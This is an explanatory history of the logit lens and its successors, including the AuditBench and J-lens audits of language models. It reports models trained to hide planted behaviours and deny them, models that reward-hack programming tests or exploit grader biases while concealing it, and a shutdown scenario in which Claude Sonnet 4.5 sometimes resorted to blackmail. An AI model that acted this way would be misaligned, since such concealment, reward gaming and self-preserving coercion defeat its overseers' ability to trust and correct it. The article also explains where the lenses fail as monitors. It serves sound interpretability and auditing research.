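The researchers gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, defending Russia's geopolitical interests or expressing scepticism about AI regulation. Some copies learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning, which only showed them replies that concealed the behaviour, or KTO, which also penalised replies that confessed. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two methods at each stage gave 56 models.

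The investigator was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if one of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

The logit lens tool ran the model on 50 general prompts and decoded layer 50. To find places where a middle layer held something the output did not show, it returned only positions where the lens's distribution was very far from the final one, with a KL divergence above 12. The researchers chose this threshold by testing values from 1 to 15 on 12 of the models.

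With chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues report that neither the logit lens nor sparse autoencoders gave much benefit on any type of model. The best tools were black-box ones that used another language model to write many varied prompts and returned all the replies:

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing many raw texts | 58.0% |
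| Writing many messages as the user | 53.2% |
| Continuing many prepared replies | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

When the investigator had to write the inputs for the black-box tools itself, it did no better than with chat alone. It never tried having the model continue raw text in two thirds of the runs where it could have. The investigator can also fail to use good evidence. On a model that cheats at programming tests, the autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Because of it, a tool with a low score may still be useful.

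The lens's settings may also have made it perform worse. A very large divergence can mean that the model represents something it does not output, but it can equally mean that the lens misreads the state. A plain logit lens does not correct for such misreadings, so the filter may select some of its worst readings. A behaviour that appears only in discussions of AI laws may also be inactive on general prompts. Layer 50 is somewhat earlier than the layers Fang and Marks found most readable in a related model. Nobody has tested whether changing these settings would improve the result.

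Activation oracles did better, ranking among the two best internal tools in AuditBench. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues introduced them in December 2025 as language models trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. They can reply in sentences, whereas a lens lists tokens. Patchscopes also produces descriptions, but without special training. One group of AuditBench models had learned scepticism of AI regulation from documents and received the milder training against confession. On these models, the investigator succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with the oracle, 8 with autoencoders and 1 with chat alone.

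An oracle's replies are more fluent, but Sheshadri and colleagues noted when they announced the benchmark in March 2026 that the replies were sometimes too general or noisy to guide an investigation. Because an oracle is itself trained, a plausible description may also include the oracle's own guesses, much as a tuned lens's translator can supply an answer the layer does not yet contain. An auditor still has to test the model's behaviour to confirm either kind of reading.

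The announcement also distinguishes this investigator from the one Anthropic uses internally. AuditBench is therefore research on which tools might help, and does not show that Anthropic uses the logit lens in its audits before release.

### How the test model was made

In AuditBench, how much the internal tools helped depended heavily on how the models had been trained. For models trained on documents, with only the milder training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For the corresponding models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training against confession, the internal tools did worse on average than chat alone.

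Sheshadri and colleagues found that about 11% of the examples in the stronger training had a user's message where the model's reply should have been. Models trained on this data sometimes invented messages from the user. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all their experiments.

For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models on data that contained little besides the secret. This left such strong traces in the hidden states that the internal methods worked unrealistically well on the secret-word model. They then added ten times as much unrelated conversation and retrained the models. The scores above come from the retrained models.

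Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined the problem systematically in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 models from two small open ones, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, with about a billion parameters each. Each trained model had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. For each quirk, they used up to seven training methods and adjusted the training so that the models showed the quirk about equally often. Without this adjustment, a method might seem to produce more readable models simply because it produced stronger quirks.

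In their main tests, they did not apply the logit lens to a trained model's hidden states directly. Instead, they subtracted the original model's states for the same texts and decoded the average difference:

W_U · (h_trained − h_original)

In the toy model, suppose training changes a state from (2, 1) to (2, 1.5). The lens still ranks "cat" first when applied to the new state, with a logit of 2 against 1.5 for "dog". When applied to the difference between the states, (0, 0.5), it gives 0 for "cat", 0.5 for "dog" and -0.5 for "the", which shows what training added. Comparing a model with its original is therefore easier than auditing it alone. The researchers also applied the lens to the trained models' states alone. It did better on the differences, except where its scores were no better than chance.

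The score was the total probability of the quirk-related tokens among the lens's top 100. Scoring requires already knowing the quirk, so it measures whether evidence is present, not whether an auditor would recognise it. The researchers also scored each model for the other models' quirks to estimate how high the score could be by chance. Many of the logit lens scores were no higher than this baseline.

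In the remaining results, some versions of a quirk were much easier to read with the lens than others, and no training method always produced the most readable version. The same was true of activation oracles, steering and Anthropic's Jacobian lens. Repeating the training with the data in a different order changed little, so chance in training does not easily explain the differences. But this check covered only the cake quirk, which was hard to read in any case.

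One training method built the quirk into OLMo's original post-training data, which had turned the model from a text predictor into an assistant. This is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise in practice. The resulting models were usually the least or second least readable with oracles and steering, though the Italian-food version was comparatively readable with the logit lens.

Copying a quirk from one model to another made it even harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues trained a fresh model on the replies of one that already had the quirk. Oracles then identified the quirk in 16.3% of cases on average, compared with 41.1% for directly trained models. They suggest that specially written training data gives a model an unnatural style, and that a copy does not inherit this style because it learns only from the first model's ordinary replies.

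Adding unrelated training data to make the test more realistic did not reliably make quirks harder to read. When half the data was unrelated to the quirk, the oracles' accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons on OLMo, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four. Cywiński and colleagues had used a much higher share of unrelated data and larger models, so both findings may be right.

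These quirks are harmless and the models are tiny by commercial standards, so the study does not show how well the lens would detect deception in a large model. Its results do mean that a high score on one planted behaviour is poor evidence that a method works in general. The best scores also usually required the original model for comparison, and a model whose unwanted behaviour developed gradually during training may have no clean version to subtract.

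*How to train your model organism* (2026) tested audits of models with planted biases in medical decisions. Black-box audits succeeded more often when a model's written reasoning openly used the bias in a larger share of the cases where it chose the biased answer, with a correlation of 0.79. Internal methods would be most valuable when a model keeps its bias out of the written reasoning, but their benefit varied with the bias. All three internal methods in the study helped to find racial bias, but steering lowered the recovery score for age bias by 0.21.

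## Anthropic's Jacobian lens and the attempts to reproduce it, 2026

The tuned lens corrects many of the logit lens's misreadings, but its translator may supply an answer that the layer does not yet contain. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which derives its correction from the model's own derivatives, without training. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes it as "a principled refinement of the logit lens". Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

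### From derivatives to a list of words

A derivative measures how much one number changes when another changes slightly. The Jacobian between a middle and a final hidden state is a square table with one derivative for every pair of numbers, one from each state. If the entry in row 3, column 5 is 0.2, raising the fifth number of the middle state by 0.01 raises the third number of the final state by about 0.002.

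To build the lens for layer l, Gurnee and colleagues run the model on a text and compute the Jacobian for the final state at the same position. They do the same for the final states at all later positions, which the middle state can influence through attention. They then average over the pairs of positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, drawn from material like the model's training text:

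J_l = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t), for all t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position of the middle state and t′ the position of the final one. The result is one fixed matrix for each layer. To read a hidden state, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual output step:

JLens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · LayerNorm[J_l h_l])

If J_l is the identity, this is the logit lens. A single layer turns h into h + F(h), and the derivative of that is the identity plus the derivative of F. Near the end of the network only a few such additions remain, so J_l is close to the identity and the two lenses nearly agree. (For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers in fact stopped one layer short of the end, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.)

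Unlike the tuned lens, the J-lens leaves out whatever the later layers would add regardless of the state. In the earlier two-layer toy model, the state after the first layer was (0.5, 1), and the second layer added (1.5, 0) whatever the text. The tuned lens learns that offset and gives "cat", the model's final answer. But the derivative of a constant is zero, so J is the identity here, and the J-lens gives "dog", as the logit lens does.

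In the earlier rotation example, where the later layers turn (-1, 2) into (2, 1), the derivative is the rotation matrix. The J-lens therefore gives "cat", as the tuned lens does, even if the stored state meant "dog". Because the J-lens averages the derivative across texts, it can avoid this mistake only if later layers use the same state differently in different texts.

### What the averaging is for

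A Jacobian computed on a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how it uses the concept in that prompt. Take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer "8", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Strengthening the spider concept raises the score of "8" here, but in most other texts it makes the model more likely to write "spider" at some point. The table gives invented figures for four texts.

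| Text | Change in the score of "spider" | Change in the score of "8" |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an animal | +2 | 0 |
| Describing a web | +1 | 0 |
| Counting the animal's legs | 0 | +2 |
| Telling a story | +1 | 0 |
| Average | +1 | +0.5 |

The lens would show "8" if it used the derivative from the leg-counting text alone, but with the average derivative it shows "spider", the unspoken intermediate step. A word in a J-lens reading therefore means that the state contains something that would, across many contexts, make the model more likely to say the word now or later, not that the word is predicted to be the next token.

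On Sonnet 4.5, matrices averaged over as few as ten texts already beat the logit and tuned lenses at finding unstated steps, and more text brought only modest gains. Holding the attention weights fixed, or counting only the current position, also made little difference. The last result is a little surprising because the method's definition includes later tokens, and it suggests that averaging over contexts matters more than including those tokens.

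### Three lenses on the same layers

The three lenses end with the same normalisation and unembedding and differ in what they do to the hidden state first.

| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | Identity | Trained matrix and offset | Average derivative |
| What determines the map | Nothing | The model's own next-token predictions | The effect of small changes in the middle state on final states |
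| Do later tokens count? | No | No | Yes |
| Cost | None | A short training run for each model | One pass of derivative calculations for each number in the hidden state, repeated over the texts |
| Known failures | Gibberish in early layers, and in most layers of some models | Can skip unspoken steps and show the final answer | Noise in about the first third of the layers; poor at predicting the next token; only single-token concepts |

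In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues compare the lenses on prompts that require a known intermediate step the model doesn't write out. They number layers from 0 to 100 by depth. On one prompt, the model has to get from a question about colour to the planet Mars and then to "red". The J-lens shows "color", "Mars" and "red" in that order. The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" ranked lower.

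They repeated this on six kinds of prompt, including rhymes, misspelled words and arithmetic, and scored each lens by how high it ranked the unspoken word at its best layer. The J-lens scored highest on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and word associations and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last, and on rhymes and associations it found almost nothing. The tuned lens is trained to predict the next token, so in those two sets it should show the line break or full stop that comes next at the chosen position.

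The order reverses when the lenses are judged on how closely they match the model's own prediction. The tuned lens is best at every depth, and the J-lens is worst, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable, since they built the J-lens to find intermediate concepts. That is reasonable, but it also means that their six sets of prompts favour the J-lens, because each set scores a lens on finding a word that differs from the output. The tuned lens is still the better choice for finding how early a model's answer becomes predictable.

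The comparison also shows that the tuned lens's better predictions in early layers came from its offset, which is the same for every text, as in the toy model. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's trained matrix was almost the identity, and removing the offset made its readings nearly the same as the logit lens's.

Removing a lens's direction for the unspoken word tests whether the model uses that direction. On two-step prompts, removing the J-lens direction changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens or tuned lens direction. Some of that advantage is built in, because J-lens directions are selected for their average effect on the output. Replacing one concept with another is a stricter test, because the output has to change to one particular answer.

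### Swapping the unspoken step

The product W_U J_l has one row per token, which gives each token a direction in the middle state called its J-lens vector. To swap two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues place their vectors side by side in a matrix V and compute

c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, so c contains the amount of each vector in the state, and σ exchanges the two amounts. The swap leaves the part of the state at right angles to both vectors unchanged. In the toy model with J as the identity, the vectors for "cat" and "dog" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Swapping the amounts in the state (2, 1) produces (1, 2), which changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog".

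On the spider prompt, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from "8" to "6". Across 50 such two-step questions, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the intended new answer 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The vector for "ant" might contain a little of "6", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the unspoken step took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which is hard to explain if both swaps acted on the answer. This is better evidence than a lens reading alone that the model represents the step separately and uses it.

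They also found a direction for each unspoken step without the J-lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that imply that step in different words. They split this direction into a remainder and a part that a few J-lens vectors can reproduce, which accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the direction's variance. The table shows how often a swap produced the intended answer on 90 prompts.

| What they swapped | Success |
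|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| The part that J-lens vectors reproduce | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-lens part held at its original values | 6% |

The small part did most of the work, and the remainder seems to act mainly by changing the J-lens part in later layers.

In another test, the same swap, replacing "France" with "China", changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents this example as evidence that many computations read from a single shared representation. The full test covered countries, months, animals and numbers. Swaps gave the intended answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. Failures were most common where the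 original concept's vector was only weakly present, so the J-lens may often miss the form in which the model stores a concept.

### The workspace interpretation

Swaps had no effect on some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the tokens of the question that followed. The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position also affected some tasks much more than others. At the heaviest setting, accuracy fell to near zero on two-step questions but hardly changed on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification.

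Anthropic's researchers interpret this pattern with global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes available for speech and reasoning once the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems. On their account, J-lens vectors pick out a similar shared store in a language model's middle layers, and routine processing bypasses it. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, wrote an invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They call averaging "the conceptual heart of the method", but doubt the estimate that the store holds about 25 concepts at once, because the lens counts output tokens and several tokens can describe a single thing. Tests that Anthropic added after the commentary's first draft support this doubt. When the model read lists of unrelated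 words, only about six of the words were present in the readings at any point, and one or two at any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache also point out that a transformer lacks recurrent loops like those that sustain the brain's workspace, although its successive layers may partly serve the same function.

### Audits

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it plays an email assistant. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the J-lens gave "leverage" and "scandal" on the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" on the shutdown notice. It also gave "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the scenario as staged.

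To test whether the model's apparent recognition of the test affected its behaviour, the researchers removed the J-lens vectors of "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and similar words and ran each of six versions of the scenario 30 times. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none to 13 of 180. In the other runs the model still declined, usually on ethical grounds, so its apparent recognition of the test explains only a small part of its good behaviour. The logit lens studies of planted secrets had no equivalent step of intervening on the same directions that the lens had read.

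They also examined two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. One was first trained on invented documents about cheating on programming tests and then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. They counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the top ten readings at the start of the model's replies to 40 ordinary programming requests. The words appeared often in the altered model and almost never in a clean baseline. Later safety training reduced the count but not to zero, and requests unrelated to programming gave no signal.

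These words already appeared after the model had read the documents, before reinforcement learning had rewarded cheating, so they may partly reflect the subject of the documents rather than an intention to deceive. The count was also highest when the researchers forced the reply to begin with "I", and lower over the first 20 tokens that the model wrote itself.

The second model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, such as by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the J-lens's top 25 tokens, even for a question like "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in the baseline, and the logit lens showed neither word on the altered model. This is the clearest case in the paper where the J-lens finds something in an audit that the logit lens misses. However, the researchers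 knew which words to look for. Szablewski and colleagues also found that how visible a planted quirk is to the J-lens depends on the training method used to instill the quirk.

In another experiment the researchers tried to change what the lens shows. They took 10,000 partly completed tasks, added a question asking Haiku 4.5 to reflect, and trained it only on replies that discussed ethical principles. They then tested the model without any such question. On 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress, training lowered the model's dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens vectors of 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but left the untrained model's at 0.25. In role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 such vectors raised it to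 0.23. In the role-plays, the removal also raised the untrained model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of the effect does not come from what the training added.

### What the lens cannot name

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can only show concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and a reader has to combine "prompt" and "injection". Gurnee and colleagues tried an extension that derives a direction for each of about 12,700 words from passages that lead up to the word. It handled longer words much better than the J-lens, and its performance was about the same at every word length. But it sometimes jumped to the final answer, as the tuned lens does, which is not surprising because it also fits directions to what comes next.

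A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe an animal with eight legs or a question about how many legs it has. Some of the lens's readings make no sense, and the researchers have not measured how often this happens.

The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The early layers may not yet hold anything the model could output as words, or the average derivative may be too crude an approximation across so many remaining layers. An experiment that did not use the lens partly supports the first explanation. The researchers replaced a country's starting vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38, where J-lens readings become meaningful, it switched sharply from one country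 to the other. The model's processing does seem to change at that depth, but this doesn't show that the earlier layers contain nothing a better lens could read.

The researchers also warn against treating the J-lens as a complete monitor. If routine computations bypass the directions it reads, it could miss harmful behavior that has become routine.

### Reproductions on open models

Anthropic released code for the method, and outsiders soon tried it on smaller models with public weights. *J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face article, compares the two lenses in a 34-layer Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, using a version of the spider prompt. The J-lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, then its output shifted to "legs" and "claws". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. This result agrees with Anthropic's account but comes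 from a single prompt.

*JLence*, an individual's code repository, tests the method more broadly on four models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The developer wrote the code from a description of the method and ran it on a laptop. Computing the matrices took about 90 seconds for the smallest model and 20 minutes for the largest. One prompt asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The table shows the rank of "Paris", where 0 is the highest rank.

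| Model | J-lens | Logit lens in the middle layers | Where the logit lens finds "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 2–4 at layers 7–13 | 173–7,962 | About layer 22 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 11–61 by layers 8–10 | 50,000–120,000 | About layer 22 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | About 89 by layers 7–8 | 5,000–192,000 | About layer 18 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0 by layer 25 | 4,000–150,000 | Layer 31 |

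The J-lens ranked "France" first at layer 6 of the smallest Qwen model and close behind "Paris" in the larger Gemma. The appearance of "France" shows an unspoken step, whereas the early appearance of "Paris" does not by itself, because "Paris" is the model's answer.

The swap from France to China also worked. On a chat version of the larger Gemma, "Paris" had a probability of 0.45 as the capital before the swap, and "Beijing" had 0.42 after it. But when the author applied the same swap to questions about Germany, "Beijing" rose to 0.72. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model kept Germany's answer, while the smallest Qwen model did not.

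Overlapping vectors could cause this. Suppose the J-lens vector for France is (1, 0, 0), for Germany (0.8, 0.6, 0) and for China (0, 0, 1). A state that represents Germany, (0.8, 0.6, 0), then contains 0.8 of the France vector. Swapping France for China turns the state into (0, 0.6, 0.8), which scores 0.8 for China and only 0.36 for Germany. A successful swap therefore doesn't prove that the vector represents only one country, and testing the same swap on a related concept is a useful check.

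The claim that routine tasks bypass these directions did not reproduce. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the language that the models named, but it also made them continue the passage in French. On the larger Gemma, removing 40 J-lens directions lowered performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, against 31.8% for random directions. Other abilities fell by 17.4% with the J-lens directions removed and by 42.9% with random ones removed, so removing the J-lens directions did less damage overall but was not selective. This test removed the same directions for every text, whereas Gurnee and colleagues choose them anew at each position. A test on the two Qwen models did the same as Gurnee and colleagues, but reasoning did not collapse there either, and removing random directions did at least as much damage. *JLence* attributes the failure to model size and to Anthropic's more elaborate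 way of picking out the active directions. The evidence for selectivity comes mainly from Anthropic's own models. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes an independent replication by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, which reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model.

The least favourable result for the J-lens comes from GPT-2, the model on which nostalgebraist developed the logit lens. A forum user fitted the J-lens to GPT-2 small and medium and compared how highly it and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, and the two were practically tied at the remaining layer. The J-lens also did worse at predicting the five tokens after that.

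A coding error is unlikely to explain this. The user's program reproduced the logit lens exactly when J was replaced with the identity matrix, and its derivatives matched direct measurements almost perfectly. Averaging over 150 texts instead of 30 changed little. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text helped much more, improving the J-lens's typical rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, though the logit lens still did far better. Gurnee and colleagues had found no meaningful improvement from leaving out early positions on Sonnet 4.5. The first few positions may distort the average in GPT-2 but not in Claude.

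The choice of metric explains more of the J-lens's poor result. Anthropic's own comparison ranks the J-lens last at predicting the next token, so its loss to the logit lens on that task does not contradict the paper. A good rank can also mean little. When the user set all but the largest 1% of J's entries to zero, the J-lens "won" at 7 of 11 layers, but it had only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, mostly fillers such as commas and spaces. Neither of the user's main measures tested whether the lens finds an unspoken step. The failure on the five later tokens is a bigger problem for the J-lens, since its definition counts later positions, but most of those tokens are ordinary continuations of the text, not concepts that the model is holding for later use.

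Model size may matter too. In *JLence*, the logit lens matched the model's next token at least as often as the J-lens did in the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. At layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter version, the J-lens matched it 10.7% of the time and the logit lens 2.7%. The J-lens had a similar lead in the middle layers of the larger Gemma. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the J-lens again had the higher KL divergence on Sonnet 4.5, presumably a far larger model. The measures also differ, and a lens can pick the right top token more often yet have a worse KL divergence if it gives the right token very little probability in other cases.

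The logit lens is also unusually hard to improve on in GPT-2, because the model's middle layers already decode well without correction. GPT-Neo, where the logit lens gives mostly nonsense, would be a fairer test of whether the average derivative corrects for changes between layers. Scoring both lenses on GPT-Neo, for intermediate steps the model doesn't write out as well as for the next token, would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the metric.

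## How the idea reached the laboratories, and who was credited

GPT-Neo also connects the blog post with the research that followed. EleutherAI built and released the model, nostalgebraist tried the lens on it in the 2021 notebook and got mostly useless readings, and EleutherAI researchers later worked out a correction. Much of this happened in public, on a forum and in shared code, so readers can trace most of the steps.

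### From a forum post to a software library

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist describes the finding as an observation "I've made in my work with GPT-2" and mentions no employer or university. Readers hardly needed such credentials, because the model was public and the notebook ran in a web browser, where they could try the lens on new sentences themselves.

One reader, Volpato, commented that the "plasma" example looked like the forgetting and recovery of tokens known from blank-filling models, and wondered whether next-token models develop this behaviour once they are large enough. Volpato asked whether this was already known and added, "If not, I think there's a paper in here."

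In November 2022, Aryaman Arora described in a LessWrong discussion how the lens fails on GPT-Neo. Arora added that people on EleutherAI's Discord, the chat server where its volunteers meet, had said that probes could recover very good predictions from the middle layers of the larger GPT-Neo models. A probe that turns a middle layer into a full set of token probabilities is close to what became the tuned lens, and the tuned lens paper came out four months later. Arora didn't name the people who had trained the probes, so the remark shows only that people at EleutherAI were already discussing the problem.

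In the documentation for the *Tuned Lens* software, FAR and EleutherAI credit the original conception to Igor Ostrovsky and Stella Biderman, both at EleutherAI. Researchers from the two organisations then built the library together. The suggested citation for the paper still reads "to appear", which suggests the software came out slightly before the paper.

Ostrovsky, one of the two people behind the original idea, is listed sixth among eight authors in the suggested citation. FAR AI's page for the paper by Belrose and colleagues, dated 14 March 2023, lists Ostrovsky fifth, and a later version of the paper lists Ostrovsky second. The order of names is therefore not a consistent guide to Ostrovsky's contribution.

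At the end of the paper, Belrose and colleagues thank nostalgebraist "for discussions leading to this paper". They don't describe the discussions, but the wording implies that nostalgebraist influenced the project directly and not only through the post. They also thank CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, for computing resources, and the OPT team for help with training a lens on Meta's models, both of which a blogger working alone would have struggled to get.

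The lens also reached this group through two of its eight members, Halawi and Steinhardt, who had already used the original version in their study of false examples. That study was under review at a conference when the tuned lens paper appeared.

EleutherAI's *Interpretability* page now lists the library among its releases, alongside the Pythia models. Users can install it with a single command and no longer have to copy code from someone's notebook.

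There is less evidence of how the lens entered the AI companies. One plausible link is Neel Nanda, who co-wrote Anthropic's 2021 paper on transformer circuits, created TransformerLens and later worked at Google DeepMind. A podcast interview with Nanda from February 2023 links to the post. None of this shows who introduced the lens at either company. People connected with Anthropic still send readers to the original post. The teams behind the secret-word study and AuditBench, which had Anthropic advisers or staff, both linked to it when they announced their results on LessWrong in October 2025 and March 2026.

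### Citations, links and votes

The tuned lens paper's bibliography lists "nostalgebraist", in lower case, in place of a surname and LessWrong in place of a journal. The 2021 notebook has its own entry, with its Google Colab address. References like these are normal in this part of the field. The same bibliography includes forum posts by Millidge and Black and by a team at Redwood Research, as well as the TransformerLens code repository.

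Citing the notebook separately also avoids some confusion about dates. nostalgebraist kept editing the post after publishing it, so a reference to "nostalgebraist, 2020" leads to a page that includes a note from 2021.

The page for *interpreting GPT* lists later forum posts and comments that link to it, 76 in all up to July 2026:

| Year | Links to the post |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 |
| 2021 | 5 |
| 2022 | 12 |
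| 2023 | 20 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 14 |
| 2026, to July | 10 |

Only six of these date from before 2022, so the lens caught on slowly even on its own forum. The rise in 2022 and 2023 coincides with the first circuit studies of GPT-2 and the release of TransformerLens, but it may only reflect growing interest in interpretability among the forum's users. The list has a few duplicates, such as a reading list that appears on two forums, and it leaves out academic papers. One reader guessed that the logit lens post was the most cited LessWrong post in the academic literature and asked for figures, but nobody in the discussion supplied any.

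LessWrong also runs a retrospective review, in which users vote on posts from an earlier year. In *2020 Review*, the organisers asked users to consider what each post from that year had added to the conversation and whether it was "epistemically sound". Users nominated 400 posts, according to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*. Of these, 121 received at least one written review and went on to the final vote, in which 211 people took part.

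The logit lens post seems to have had solid support, since *2020 Review Article*, a January 2022 survey of posts from 2020, focuses mainly on those with enough votes and links to it. A project for estimating the risk of catching Covid came first among all voters, and a draft report on AI timelines came first among both established users and members of the Alignment Forum, a companion site for research on AI alignment.

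### What was new after the BERT paper

A reader asked people to cite the paper by Kao and colleagues alongside the post, and wrote that the paper "invents essentially the same technique as the logit lens".

Kao and colleagues knew they had a method, not just an odd result. They called it "a brand new way" to analyse BERT's layers and stressed that, unlike an ordinary probe, it needs no training.

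| | Kao and colleagues | nostalgebraist |
|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2020 | August 2020 |
| Models | BERT and ALBERT, which fill in blanks | GPT-2, which predicts the next token |
| Decoder | The model's output layer, which has a hidden layer of its own | Normalisation and a single matrix |
| Extra training | None | None |
| What they compared the readings with | The input text | Mainly the model's final prediction |
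| Main use | Making a model deeper by copying its layers | Following a prediction through the layers |

The differences between the models matter more than may appear from the table, because GPT-2 is the only one in which an early prediction can usually be told apart from what is left of the input.

GPT-2's simpler output step also turned out to be useful. Apart from normalisation, it is one matrix multiplication, so each logit is a sum of contributions from the model's components. BERT's output layer first passes the hidden state through a non-linear function, so its logits can't be split this way. For example, if the function turns negative numbers into zero and two components contribute 2 and -1, applying it to their sum gives 1, but applying it to each contribution and adding the results gives 2. Direct logit attribution, the starting point for much of the circuit research on GPT-2, therefore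 follows easily from nostalgebraist's version but not from the one for BERT.

Kao and colleagues should get credit for applying a transformer's own output layer to all its hidden states before nostalgebraist did. nostalgebraist should get credit for the next-token version, the idea that its readings are successive guesses, and the name. Papers that say the post introduced the technique are right about the name, but they leave out Kao's earlier work on BERT. Jastrzębski and colleagues had already tried something similar in 2017, on the last few blocks of an image network. Belrose and colleagues cite that paper but not Kao's.

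### Would someone else have found it?

Someone else had used the basic operation behind the logit lens before nostalgebraist's post. Geva and colleagues also used it, on a next-token model, in December 2020, so it appeared three times within a year. The first two uses seem to be independent, since nostalgebraist wrote of not having seen the observation elsewhere.

Engineers had a separate reason to read predictions from middle layers. They were working on early exit, in which a model stops computing before its last layer. By 2022, they had extended it from classifiers such as DeeBERT to language modelling with a system called CALM, which Belrose and colleagues cite. A text generator that stops early has to produce its next-token prediction from a middle layer, so this work would probably have led to something like the logit lens even if nobody had wanted to interpret the layers.

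Yom Din and colleagues proposed their matrices in March 2023, the same month as the tuned lens, so some sort of trained lens would very likely have appeared without EleutherAI. But the two methods don't show what would have happened if nostalgebraist had never posted, because Mor Geva, who worked on the Yom Din project, had also co-written the 2022 paper by Dar and colleagues, which cites the post.

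The best argument for the post's importance is that the researchers who developed the technique further mostly started from it rather than from the paper on BERT. Kao and colleagues had released that paper seven months earlier and openly claimed a new method of analysis.

The choice of GPT-2 probably mattered more than the name, although the name did catch on, and there is now a tuned lens, a Future Lens, a coda lens and a Jacobian lens. Much of the later research was on next-token models, so a demonstration on BERT would have seemed less relevant whatever it was called. Kao and colleagues also gave half of their short paper, and part of its title, to improving BERT's test scores, so a reader looking for interpretability tools could easily have overlooked it.

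The effect of the runnable code is harder to judge. It made the lens easy to try, but it was online for more than a year before people on the forum showed much interest. A few careful users may have mattered more than a large audience. For instance, Arora's description of GPT-Neo's unreadable layers came from the 2021 notebook.

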